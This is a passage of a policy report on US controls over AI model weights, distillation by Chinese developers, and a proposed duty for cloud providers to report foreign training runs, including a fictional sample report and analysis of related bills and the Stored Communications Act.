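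Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who had written an encryption program as a graduate student at Berkeley, sued to publish it. In May 1999 a federal appeals court in California ruled for him two to one. The majority held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, can be speech under the First Amendment. It found the licensing system unconstitutional because officials had wide discretion, faced no firm deadline and did not have to defend their refusals in court. The full court withdrew the opinion that September to rehear the case, but never reheard it because the government changed the rules first. *Bernstein* therefore isn't binding precedent, although people often cite it as such.

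Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs for a course on computers and the law. In April 2000, another federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The ruling stands, but it did not strike down the controls. The court sent the case back to the trial judge to consider the new rules, and said that judges should take into account what encryption software does when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it.

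The government had relaxed the controls in January 2000. Companies could now export retail encryption products with keys of any length to most countries after a one-time technical review. Anyone could post encryption source code online after notifying the government of its web address. Some review and reporting requirements remain, along with bans on exports to certain destinations. American software companies had argued for years that they were losing customers to foreign competitors, and this argument probably contributed to the change at least as much as the lawsuits did.

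Controlling code and training methods closely resembles controlling encryption. A skilled programmer anywhere could write a strong encryption program from a published description, so the controls mostly affected companies that obeyed them. The weights of a leading closed model are different because no one can recreate them from a research paper without a large cluster, so a control on the file could protect something that others do not already have.

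### Are model weights speech?

No U.S. appeals court is known to have decided whether the First Amendment covers model weights. People who think it does can cite *Junger*, which protected source code even though most of the public cannot read it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, applied the First Amendment to a program for removing the copy protection from DVDs. It did not have to find that code is readable prose to treat it as speech. Researchers publish weights so that others can examine them, test claims about them and build on them, much as programmers share code.

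The opposing argument is that training software, not a person, set the 671 billion numbers in V3, and no one can read them to learn what the model will do. They resemble object code, the machine-readable form of a program, and the *Bernstein* majority expressly left undecided whether object code is protected speech. Even in *Corley*, the court upheld an order against posting the DVD program because the order was aimed at what the program did. When a rule targets function, the government has to show that the rule serves an important interest and restricts no more speech than it needs to. Preventing a foreign military from obtaining a powerful cyberweapon might well meet that standard.

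A requirement to get a license before publishing is a prior restraint, which American courts are especially reluctant to allow. The speech argument is therefore strongest for open weights, which the United States does not license anyway. It is weakest for private transfers of closed weights, because a developer who sells a secret file to a foreign company has a weaker claim to be taking part in public discussion.

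### The one direct control on weights

The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to the list of controlled items, under a new Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), 4E091. Exporting these weights to any country required a license unless an exception applied.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted time to understand the risks of each generation of models before the weights spread. Because the rule controlled where the weights could be kept, people abroad could still use the most advanced American models through apps and application programming interfaces (APIs), which let a customer's software send questions to a model and receive answers. BIS also recognized that American companies may need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well, so it made an exception for companies headquartered in the United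 States and 18 allied places, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan. These companies could keep the weights in most other countries if the facility met certain security requirements.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security exempted open-weight models from its AI Diffusion Rule, citing its general practice and a 2024 government report on them. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) describes the rule's compute threshold as adjustable. The rule also left out closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, since it makes little sense to restrict a model when a better one is freely available. But this meant that a Chinese company could have freed American developers' closed models from the control by publishing a more powerful open-weight model.

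In *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs*, the law firm Steptoe estimated that 10²⁶ operations cost about $70 million and stated that no system had reached that level. Epoch AI's estimates contradict the second claim, putting Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, at several times the 10²⁶ threshold. The 70-billion-weight model in the running example, at 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, would have reached about one-sixteenth of the threshold.

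The rule also covered some weights that foreign companies produced abroad. According to the rule text in AGORA, U.S. export rules applied to weights above the threshold if they came from a foreign "plant", in effect a data center, containing controlled American chips. If the developer in Beijing had trained a closed model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations on Nvidia chips in Malaysia, the weights would have been subject to U.S. law, and sending them to Beijing would have required a license. Fine-tuning the model or compressing the weights would not have removed the control.

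BIS could not easily see the download, so it also looked to the cloud provider. A provider that helped train a model above the threshold for a company from outside the allied group was supposed to treat this as a red flag, ask whether the customer planned to export the model, and either apply for a license or tell the customer to do so. A provider that ignored the risk might have aided a violation. Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* argues that this effectively restricted the rental of chips to Chinese AI developers, and that dropping the rule reopened the gap. The control on weights would therefore have mattered partly as a way to reach compute providers, who were easier to find than the file.

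BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told enforcement officials not to apply the rule while it awaited formal repeal. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) attributes the decision to protests from industry and from American partners and allies. A major complaint was that the rule limited chip sales to friendly countries, including Israel and much of the European Union. The control on weights was repealed along with the rest of the rule, so its repeal is weak evidence about whether such a control could work.

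The November 2026 rule removed ECCN 4E091 and, according to Holland & Knight, the provision on weights produced abroad. No export control now applies specifically to closed weights, though the general rules on embargoed countries and blacklisted companies still cover them. But under the new rule's hardware controls, a chip exporter may need a license if it has reason to know that a data center's customer is training models for a Chinese company or providing models to one.

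### Distillation

A company can also gain some of a model's abilities without getting its weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The developer writes a large set of questions, sends them to the teacher, collects the answers and discards the bad ones. Training software then adjusts the student's weights to make those answers more likely.

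If x is a question and the teacher's answer consists of the tokens y₁, y₂, and so on, the student's error is −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁), where p is the probability the student gives each token after seeing the question and the earlier tokens. This is ordinary training on the teacher's answers. The student can learn more from each token in an answer when its developer also has the teacher's probabilities for every possible token, but commercial services usually return only the text or a few of the probabilities.

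Developers commonly distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but American companies' terms of service prohibit competitors from distilling their models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The same month, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was trying to use distillation to benefit from American models.

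The accounts in Anthropic's figures averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each. Such an account could belong to an ordinary heavy user, so a company has to compare many accounts to recognize a campaign. This resembles the problem of a training run split among several cloud providers, except that here one company has all the records. According to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun sharing information to detect distillation.

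It is less clear how much the Chinese companies gained. If an answer averages 1,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges yield 16 billion tokens, which would cost $240,000 at $15 per million. That much text is about 0.1 percent of the 15 trillion tokens in the running example, far too little to train a large language model from scratch. It may still be valuable later in training, when developers teach skills such as programming with smaller sets of carefully chosen examples that are expensive to produce by hand. Outsiders can't measure the benefit without training the same model with and without the teacher's answers.

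DeepSeek had answered a similar accusation in 2025. In material published with its *Nature* paper on R1, a reasoning model built on V3, it denied deliberately training on answers from OpenAI's models but said that the web pages in its training data contained some. This is plausible because AI-generated text is common online, so an unexplained resemblance between two models is weak evidence that one was deliberately trained on the other's answers. Anthropic's account records, which the 2025 denial doesn't address, are stronger evidence, although outsiders cannot check them.

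Critics also pointed out that American developers have trained their models on other people's work without permission. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. That may weaken the company's moral position, but it doesn't affect whether distillation helps China catch up.

*US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported in July that Anthropic wanted tighter export controls because distillation was helping Chinese rivals close the gap quickly. Developers who use distillation still need chips to train the student model and serve customers. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) similarly urges the government to address the connection between distillation and access to advanced chips. But if distillation reduces the compute developers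 need, a given chip control will delay them less than it used to.

### The BLADE Act and other responses

On April 23, 2026, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum on distillation. The Associated Press reported that the administration singled out China (*Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models*, 2026).

A House bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would direct the government to identify Chinese and Russian entities that improperly copy American models through queries. The government would then consider adding them to the Commerce Department's blacklist, the Entity List, or imposing financial sanctions. A report from the House committee on China goes further, proposing that the Commerce Department treat model extraction as industrial espionage, according to The Straits Times.

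Senators Bill Hagerty and Andy Kim and two colleagues introduced the US Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (BLADE Act) on August 5. The bill aims to stop foreign adversaries from extracting the key technical features of American-owned closed-source models. It therefore leaves out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The bill went to the Banking Committee and is not known to have had a vote. The laws it cites include the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which presidents use to freeze foreign companies' assets and forbid transactions with them.

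Such penalties come after the copying. They can make a company's access to American customers, banks or suppliers depend on its conduct, but they cannot remove what a student model has learned. The government also has to decide how much querying is too much. A university that collects 50,000 answers to study a model's political bias is technically doing much the same thing as a competitor collecting training data. In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado (2026) supports the House bill's aim but warns that, without changes, it could discourage legitimate research. A July bill described in Senator Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) avoids some of this difficulty because it would help AI companies cooperate against distillation and model theft.

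So far, developers have acted faster than the government to prevent distillation. In October, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported that the government had not blacklisted any Chinese open-weight developer over distillation. Meanwhile, Anthropic had begun to prevent users from altering conversation history, a technique that could help them extract the model's reasoning.

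### The case for guarding models as well

Protecting a closed model's weights still makes sense, even though weights are hard to regulate, because the model is a file in a known place and its owner has every reason to keep it there. In 2024, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from bribing employees to breaking into the computers, and recommended defenses. They thought existing security measures could stop many less capable attackers, but stopping the most capable governments would take measures that did not yet exist.

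The size of a weights file can help defenders, although the file is still much easier to copy than a cluster is to move. If a facility limits outgoing traffic to one megabit per second, copying V3's weights out takes 62 days. The same connection could still carry roughly 30,000 tokens per second of answers to users, because those are only text. Anthropic announced limits of this kind in May 2025. A busy service needs a faster connection, which would also let someone copy the file out sooner, but security staff could still notice the unusually large transfer.

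Failing to protect model weights from theft would also undermine the controls on chips. Even if the United States denied a Chinese company the hardware for a year-long training run, the company could steal a trained model's weights in an afternoon.

Neither approach works for published models, because cutting off the developer's chips will not affect the copies other people already have. A government worried about a specific danger, such as help with biological weapons, would have to get the developer to test the model before release and withhold it if necessary. It can require this of domestic developers, but would need the other government's cooperation for foreign ones.

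### Policy on open weights

When BIS exempted open weights, it cited a July 2024 report from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce Department agency. President Biden had requested the report in Executive Order 14110. The NTIA looked at marginal risk, the danger that published weights add beyond that of closed models, search engines and other existing tools. It concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting the open models then available, but it did not rule out restricting later ones. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it regularly and be ready to act if the risks grew.

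The Trump administration went from tolerating open weights to promoting them. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American developers to publish models, partly so that companies and researchers around the world would build on American models rather than Chinese ones. This gives the government a reason to keep the exclusion for published software, since a license requirement would apply to the developers it wants to encourage.

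The policy came under strain in the summer of 2026, when Moonshot published its open-weight model Kimi K3. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, wrote that the release had compressed a year of unresolved policy debate into a single news cycle. American export controls do little to restrict the model, because its weights came from China and were free to download. According to Zhou, the United States has responded with technical defenses against distillation, bans on government purchases and support for domestic open-weight models, but not with a general ban on Chinese open-weight models. A purchasing ban can keep Kimi K3 out of federal agencies, but it doesn't affect a company in Jakarta that has already downloaded the model.

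## The proposed duty on U.S. cloud providers to report foreign training runs

The United States could do little about Kimi K3 once Moonshot had published it. To learn of such a model earlier, a government needs information while the model is being trained, and when a foreign developer rents its chips, the company renting them out is the natural one to ask. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to report large training runs by foreign customers. The proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), never took effect, but its 38 pages set out in detail what such a duty would involve.

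### From hackers to AI training

The proposal began as a measure against hackers. A foreign hacker can rent an American server under a false name, attack a power company from it, and move to another server before investigators have traced the first. If the hacker rents through a foreign reseller that doesn't record its customers' identities, a subpoena to the American provider may yield only the reseller's name.

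In response, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term. It directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring U.S. providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) to verify the identity of foreign customers and keep records on them. It also let the department restrict foreign accounts involved in hacking. The department requested comments that September and received 21.

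In October 2023, section 4.2(c) of President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required the Commerce Department to propose a rule that U.S. cloud providers report when a foreign person deals with them to train a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity. Foreign resellers would have to send similar reports to their American supplier, and rules proposed under section 4.2(d) would require them to verify their customers' identities. Both orders rely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

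Because of this history, the Bureau of Industry and Security limited the duty to large AI models that might help hackers and other malicious cyber actors. Its definition includes models that could help with deceptive messages, disinformation or finding software flaws. Almost any leading language model can write a deceptive email, so the condition excludes few leading language models. But it could exclude a large model that only designs proteins, even if officials worried about its use in biological weapons.

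### Which companies would have to report

A U.S. IaaS provider is any U.S. person that offers IaaS, including American resellers. U.S. persons are citizens, permanent residents, companies formed under American law, and anyone located in the United States; everyone else is a foreign person.

In the running example, a developer in Beijing rents chips in Malaysia through a reseller in Singapore. The proposal applies to the cloud provider in Malaysia if it is a branch of an American company, because a branch is legally part of its parent. It does not apply to a company incorporated in Malaysia, even one that uses only American chips or is a subsidiary of an American company. Several commenters had argued in 2021 that covering foreign subsidiaries would go beyond the president's order, and the department agreed. An American cloud company could therefore keep a foreign data center outside the duty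 by operating it through a foreign subsidiary.

This may have a limit, because a "U.S. IaaS product" includes any such service that a U.S. person owns, wherever it operates. A Malaysian subsidiary that sells capacity belonging to its American parent might therefore count as a foreign reseller, in which case the parent would have to collect its reports. The proposal doesn't discuss this situation.

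The reseller in Singapore clearly counts as a foreign reseller if its supplier is a U.S. provider. The supplier would have to make sure the reseller checks its customers, and pass on any reports about their training runs to the U.S. government. So the developer in Beijing could appear in a report without having dealt with an American company. If the supplier knew that the reseller had failed to fix problems with its checks, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days. But if the Singapore company sells to another reseller in Jakarta, the U.S. provider has no contract with the company that deals with the developer, and depends on the Singapore reseller to get the facts from the one in Jakarta.

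A Chinese company's American subsidiary is a harder case. Suppose the Beijing developer forms a Delaware company that rents chips in Virginia. That company is a U.S. person, but the provider must also identify its beneficial owners, the individuals who exercise substantial control over it or own at least 25 percent of it. If the founder controls the subsidiary from Beijing, the provider must verify his identity. If he lives in California, he is also a U.S. person. If the parent's shares are widely held, the only beneficial owner the provider finds may be the subsidiary's American manager. The definition of beneficial owner doesn't explain how to count shares held through a parent company.

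For training reports, the proposed test is instead whether a transaction is "by, for, or on behalf of a foreign person". This covers a subsidiary that trains a model for its foreign parent, if the cloud provider knows whom the model is for, but one that trains a model for its own American business could argue that no report is due. The export rules avoid much of this difficulty because they are based on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters.

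The third hard case is a managed platform. IaaS includes bare servers, virtual machines and provider-managed services, as long as customers can run software they choose. A platform that accepts a customer's training program would probably qualify, but a fine-tuning service that takes only the customer's examples and runs the provider's program probably would not.

In one of the proposal's examples, an American company agrees to train a model for a foreign company and has to report it. The duty applies only to infrastructure-as-a-service providers, so presumably the American company in the example is one. A company that trains models to order on its own chips, without renting them out, might fall outside the rule. In another example, the company doing the training keeps its hardware in someone else's building, and that company, rather than the building's owner, has to file the report.

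### Checking customers

Each provider would have to write and follow a Customer Identification Program, a procedure for identifying its customers. The provider would collect every customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and IP addresses and, for companies, the names of the beneficial owners. Once the provider had established that the customer and all beneficial owners were U.S. persons, the rule would no longer apply to the account.

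The provider would then verify the identities of the foreign customers and owners. It could use documents, such as a passport, or other evidence, such as a company register, as long as it formed a reasonable belief about the customer's true identity. The department left out national identification numbers after commenters called them too burdensome. The provider would also have to decide in advance what to do when verification failed, such as limiting the account, watching it more closely or closing it. It would keep the records for two years after the account was closed or last used.

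Every year the provider would certify to the Commerce Department that it had reviewed and updated its program. The filing would describe how the provider checks identities and detects large training runs, list its foreign resellers, and state how many foreign accounts it had not yet verified. A new provider would have to file before opening its first foreign account. The department could demand a copy of any program within ten days and request an audit.

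A provider could be exempted from most of these requirements by setting up an approved program to detect and stop abuse of its servers. Working with law enforcement and sharing threat data with other providers would count in its favor. Exempt providers would still have to file training reports.

### When a report is due

Section 7.308 of the proposal would require a provider to report when it has "knowledge" of a transaction, by or for a foreign person, that results or could result in the training of a covered model. As in the Export Administration Regulations, "knowledge" means actual knowledge or awareness of a high probability. Later interpretive rules would set how large a training run must be to count.

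The words "could result" are broad. A foreign bank might rent 20,000 chips to answer customers' questions with a finished model, but it could also use the same chips to train a new one. Read literally, the rule might require the cloud provider to report the bank. The proposal's examples all involve a plan to train a model, and a final rule could have limited the duty to such plans.

Two of these examples cover less obvious deals. In one, an American cloud company invests in a foreign developer and pays partly in credits for computing time. The company has to report if it has reason to believe the developer will spend the credits on a covered model. In the other, a planned model is too small to report, but changes during training make it large enough. The provider has to report once it has reason to believe the model will qualify.

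The provider has 15 calendar days to report, counted from the transaction or from learning that it has taken place. The proposal counts signing a training agreement as a transaction, so a report could reach the government before training starts. A foreign reseller also has 15 days to report to its American supplier, which must forward the report within 30 days of the transaction. These deadlines can conflict. If the reseller learns what its customer is doing 40 days after the transaction, it can still report on time, but its supplier is already late.

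Commerce may then ask for more information on anything that raises national security concerns, and the provider has 15 days to answer. The provider also has 15 days to correct a report after learning that it was inaccurate when filed.

### A sample report

The example report below assumes the duty is in force. It covers a fictional Chinese customer of a fictional American provider, Prairie Cloud. The two companies signed their agreement on March 2, 2027, so the report is due by March 17.

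| Required information | Entry |
|---|---|
| Customer | Qinghe Language Technology Co., Ltd., also known as Qinghe AI |
| Principal place of business | 88 Example Road, Haidian District, Beijing |
| Origin of the training request | Beijing |
| Place of incorporation | China |
| Beneficial owners | Lin Wei, founder, 41 percent of shares (ultimate owner); Chen Yu, chief executive, substantial control |
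| Payment | Bank transfers from an account ending in 4471; customer number 20718 |
| Contact | compute@qinghe.example; +86 10 5555 0100 |
| IP addresses and times of access | 203.0.113.24, March 2, 2027, 09:14 UTC; full log attached |
| Estimated size of the run | 1.03 × 10²⁶ floating-point operations |
| Expected dates | April 1 to August 29, 2027 |
| Training practices and chips | Language model trained from scratch on 20,000 Nvidia H100s |
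| Protection of model weights | Encrypted storage; 12 employees have access |
| Relevant security incidents, last four years | One: in 2025 a departing employee copied model source code |
| Certification | Prairie Cloud certifies the report as true, correct and complete, March 15, 2027 |

Prairie Cloud would have collected most of the customer information when it opened the account. It could calculate an upper limit on the run's computation from its own records. At full rated speed, 20,000 H100s would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations in 150 days. The lower figure in the report assumes 40 percent of that speed and probably comes from Qinghe. Only Qinghe is likely to know about the stolen source code, yet Prairie Cloud has to certify the whole report.

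The required information would not include what the model was for, where the chips were, or whether Qinghe planned to publish the weights. Commerce would learn these important facts only if it asked in a follow-up.

Suppose Qinghe doubles the length of the run in June. The March report was accurate when Prairie Cloud filed it, so the duty to correct errors doesn't apply. Prairie Cloud might have to report the extension as a new transaction, but the text is unclear.

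Filing the report wouldn't delay the training either. Section 7.308 has no waiting period, and it doesn't require Prairie Cloud to refuse the business.

### Special measures and penalties

The power to cut off customers comes from the hacking order. The "special measures" would let the Secretary of Commerce prohibit or set conditions on accounts for a particular foreign person or for people in a foreign country. To restrict a person, the Secretary would need reasonable grounds to find that the person had a pattern of obtaining American IaaS for malicious cyber activity or of offering it to others who use it that way. Restricting a country would require a significant number of such people there.

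The Secretary would consult other departments and weigh the harm to American providers and legitimate customers. A measure would last up to 365 days unless the Secretary extended it, and providers would have at least 180 days to comply. Hackers can change servers in an afternoon, so they could move long before a measure took effect. The delay is also longer than Qinghe's entire training run.

Training a powerful model is not in itself grounds for a special measure, so if Qinghe has no connection to hacking, this part of the proposal doesn't let the Secretary close its account. The department could still recommend precautions to Prairie Cloud after a compliance assessment, or review the deal under its separate powers over foreign technology transactions.

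Anyone who violates the rules, including a provider that fails to report, could face a civil penalty of up to $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Qinghe's run uses 72 million chip-hours. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the rental is worth $144 million, so Prairie Cloud could face a penalty of up to $288 million for not reporting the run. Willful violations could also bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

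### What Commerce expected it to cost

The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated the total cost at between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide mainly because the bureau did not know how many companies it would regulate. It identified about 25 direct providers. For the upper estimate it added all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, while acknowledging that most of them probably don't resell cloud services.

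The low total comes to about $11,000 per provider, which is hard to believe for a large cloud company. The department expected identifying and verifying each customer to take 20 minutes. At that rate, a provider that opened 100,000 foreign accounts a year would need about 33,000 hours, or 16 full-time employees, for this task alone. The estimate covers only administrative work, not business that providers lose to foreign competitors.

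The department also expected a training report to take 20 minutes on average. That may be enough time to copy Qinghe's details from an account file, but not to ask about its security practices and check the answers. Even if each report took a week, though, the reports would be a small part of the total cost, because few customers train models on this scale. In the high estimate, checking customers costs about $71.5 million a year, and keeping the identification programs up to date costs about $72.8 million.

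The department's estimate of the government's own costs contains an arithmetic error. It assumed that two employees would each spend ten hours on each of 500 filings, at $102.30 an hour, and calculated a total of $409,200. The correct total is $1,023,000.

### Objections from industry and others

Some commenters in 2021 said that skilled hackers would evade identity checks. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, made a similar argument about the full proposal in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024). It warned that bad actors would adapt, and cited a presidential advisory committee's finding that no method can quickly and accurately separate foreign from domestic abuse across routine online business. ITIF recommended a strategy against all abuse of American servers, wherever the attacker is.

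This objection is strong against checking millions of small accounts, because a hacker needs only one server for a few days and can pay with a stolen card. It is much weaker against requiring reports of training runs. A customer that wants 20,000 chips for five months negotiates a contract, which gives the provider plenty of time to find out who is behind it. The customer can still use an American front company, but only one that could plausibly spend $144 million.

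Cloud companies also worried about losing customers. Commenters in 2021 warned that the threat of special measures would drive foreign customers to providers based elsewhere. A small business in Brazil can easily switch if an American provider asks for its owners' names. A customer who needs a very large cluster has less choice, since five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power. But if large customers did leave, the government would no longer get reports on them. Most commenters wanted the department to weigh the costs against the security benefits. Some asked it to let providers adapt their checks to the risk, which it did.

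The privacy objection is that a provider has to collect information from everyone to find out who is foreign. Americans with good reasons to rent a server anonymously, such as journalists protecting sources, would have to identify themselves. The department asked whether providers should delete the data once they had established that an account was entirely American, but it didn't propose to require this. Limiting the checks to customers who rent many chips would be better, because it would exempt the journalists and still cover Qinghe.

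European law is a further problem. The General Data Protection Regulation lets companies process personal data to meet a legal obligation, but only if the obligation comes from EU or member-state law. A provider would need other grounds for giving the U.S. government a German shareholder's details. In response to the 2021 comments, the department said the information was either unprotected or covered by exemptions, but it did not name the exemptions.

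AI policy researchers have generally been more favorable. Sastry and colleagues, for example, want cloud providers to report very large uses of compute. But the proposal does little about runs split among several providers. If Qinghe used five, each part of its run might be too small to report. A provider that knew about the whole plan would arguably still have to report it, but Qinghe would have no reason to tell any of them.

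### After the repeal of Order 14110

President Trump revoked Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. Order 13984, which he had signed himself, is not known to have been revoked, so the department still has instructions to deal with identity checks and special measures.

The training reports have a weaker legal basis. The proposal lists Order 13984 and an earlier order on technology supply chains among its legal authorities, but not Order 14110, so the department could argue that section 7.308 doesn't depend on the repealed order. But Order 13984 covers identities, records and restrictions on accounts, and only Order 14110 included the instruction to require reports on AI training. To revive the duty without this legal risk, the president would need to issue a new order or Congress would need to pass a law.

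The Commerce Department is not known to have finalized or formally withdrawn the proposal, so American cloud providers have never had to file these reports. No other known federal rule imposes a general duty to report foreign training runs.

Some narrower reporting duties apply. An American provider that blocks or rejects a deal because of U.S. financial sanctions generally has to report it to the Treasury Department within ten business days. If the sanctioned customer wanted to train a model, the report might mention that. Chip export licenses can also require information about remote users.

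At the beginning of 2026, the department could not readily use export law in place of the proposal. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026) noted that BIS did not then consider cloud computing services to be exports. The Remote Access Security Act would change this. The November 2026 rule regulates the export of the chips and contains no general duty to report training runs.

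### The Stored Communications Act

Prairie Cloud could not simply choose to report Qinghe. Under 18 U.S.C. 2702, part of the Stored Communications Act of 1986, companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public may not knowingly give the government their customers' records, including names and payment details, unless an exception applies. A separate ban protects the contents of what customers store, which may include Qinghe's training text and code. Renting out AI chips fits the Act's description of computer processing well, although Prairie Cloud might argue that a specially negotiated cluster is not a service "to the public".

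Qinghe doesn't lose this protection by being foreign. In *Suzlon Energy v. Microsoft* (2011), a federal appeals court held that the law protected an Indian citizen's emails on an American company's servers.

The existing exceptions do not help much. A provider can disclose information in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury, but a five-month training run is unlikely to qualify. It can also disclose what is necessary to protect its own rights or property. That exception might apply if Qinghe paid with stolen money, but probably not if Prairie Cloud only suspected that the model would help the Chinese military.

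An agency with the power to issue administrative subpoenas can use one to get a customer's name, address, payment details and network addresses from a cloud provider. This is much the same as the customer information in the sample report. But the agency first has to know which provider to ask, and about which customer. The proposed reports were meant to tell the government about customers it had not heard of.

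The proposal doesn't discuss the Stored Communications Act. The department's best argument would be that the emergency powers law behind both executive orders expressly lets the president require reports on transactions he regulates. A provider could answer that a general power to demand reports does not override the Act's specific ban on disclosing customer records. Without a court ruling, the provider would risk a fine for not reporting and a lawsuit from the customer for reporting.

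The Act allows disclosure when the customer agrees, so Prairie Cloud could require anyone renting a large cluster to accept reporting to Commerce as a term of the contract. But competitors that didn't ask for consent would have an advantage unless the government made the clause compulsory.

The restriction on non-content records applies only to disclosures to governments. Prairie Cloud could tell another cloud provider that Qinghe was renting 20,000 chips, if its contract and other laws allowed it. Providers could therefore compare records to detect a run that a customer had split among them, even though none could freely report the result to Commerce.

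### Two bills from Representative Gottheimer

Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, has tried two approaches to the problem. One is his unnumbered House draft of January 11, 2026, *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies*, which would bring back mandatory identity checks. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write rules requiring U.S. infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers to verify their foreign customers. If an entity associated with a "specified foreign entity" was using the service, the provider would have to send the verification to the intelligence agencies and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

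The draft takes its definition of a specified foreign entity from the tax code. The definition includes companies based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and companies they control elsewhere. That would help cover the Delaware subsidiary, although the duty to verify identities still applies only to "foreign customers".

The draft's title refers to training AI models, but its duties do not depend on training. A provider would have to report the identity of a Chinese company that rented one server for its website. A report on Qinghe would not include the size or dates of its training run. If the Secretary found that a customer from a specified foreign entity had used the service for malicious cyber activity, the Secretary would have to ban that customer. The draft doesn't amend the Stored Communications Act, but a court would probably treat a new law requiring the disclosure as permission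 to make it.

On June 26, 2026, Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, announced the Cloud Security Act. According to *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026), a release from the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, the bill would let cloud providers voluntarily tell the Commerce Department when they suspect misuse by customers associated with U.S. adversaries. The obstacle, according to the release, is the Stored Communications Act, which generally bars companies from disclosing customer content or records to the government.

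Moolenaar described the bill differently, saying in the Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (2026) that it "will require" cloud platforms to protect their products by verifying their users' identities. According to the announcement, the bill also gives providers tools to report misuse.

The congressional record of the introduced bill supports Gottheimer's description. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Cloud Security Act* (2026), the bill became H.R. 9546 on June 30 and went to the Judiciary Committee. Its official title includes the phrase "exceptions for notifications to the United States Government" and does not mention identity checks. The record also shows that the bill cites sections 2702(b) and 2702(c), which contain the exceptions for contents and for records. A bill that adds exceptions to a ban on disclosure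 allows providers to report but does not require them to.

Moolenaar may have been thinking of the January draft. Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* also reported that the June bill would require know-your-customer rules, using nearly the same words as the draft's title. The sponsors may have replaced the mandatory text shortly before introducing the bill, but neither is known to have explained the difference.

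| | 2024 proposal | January 2026 draft | Cloud Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Required for foreign customers | Required for foreign customers | None in the official title or the sponsor's description |
| Reason for a report | Large training run by or for a foreign person | Any use by an entity associated with a specified foreign entity | Suspected misuse by a customer associated with an adversary |
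| Recipient | Commerce Department | Intelligence agencies and CISA | Commerce Department |
| Reports | Mandatory | Mandatory | Voluntary |
| Status | No final rule known | Draft without a bill number | In committee; no vote known |

The Cloud Security Act would fix a problem that the 2024 proposal did not address. It also goes further in one respect, because an exception for contents could let a provider hand over a customer's code or training text, which the proposal did not require. A law could combine such an exception, limited to customer records, with a duty to report the largest training runs.

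If reporting were voluntary, Prairie Cloud could tell Commerce about Qinghe and risk losing a $144 million contract, or it could keep quiet. If a year passed without reports, officials would not know whether Chinese companies had stopped training on American servers or whether providers had chosen not to report them.

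## How large is a large training run?

Before Prairie Cloud could report Qinghe's run, it would have to know whether the run was large enough to require a report. The 2024 proposal left that threshold to later rules. Other American and European rules set thresholds, but for different quantities: the operations in a whole training run, the speed of a cluster, or the capacity a data center makes available to certain customers.

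### What each threshold counts

Executive Order 14110 used 10²⁶ operations as its threshold for a large model. The European Union's 2024 AI Act uses 10²⁵. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above its threshold has unusually strong capabilities, which gives the developer extra duties. Both thresholds count total operations, so 10,000 chips running for one month count the same as 1,000 chips running for ten.

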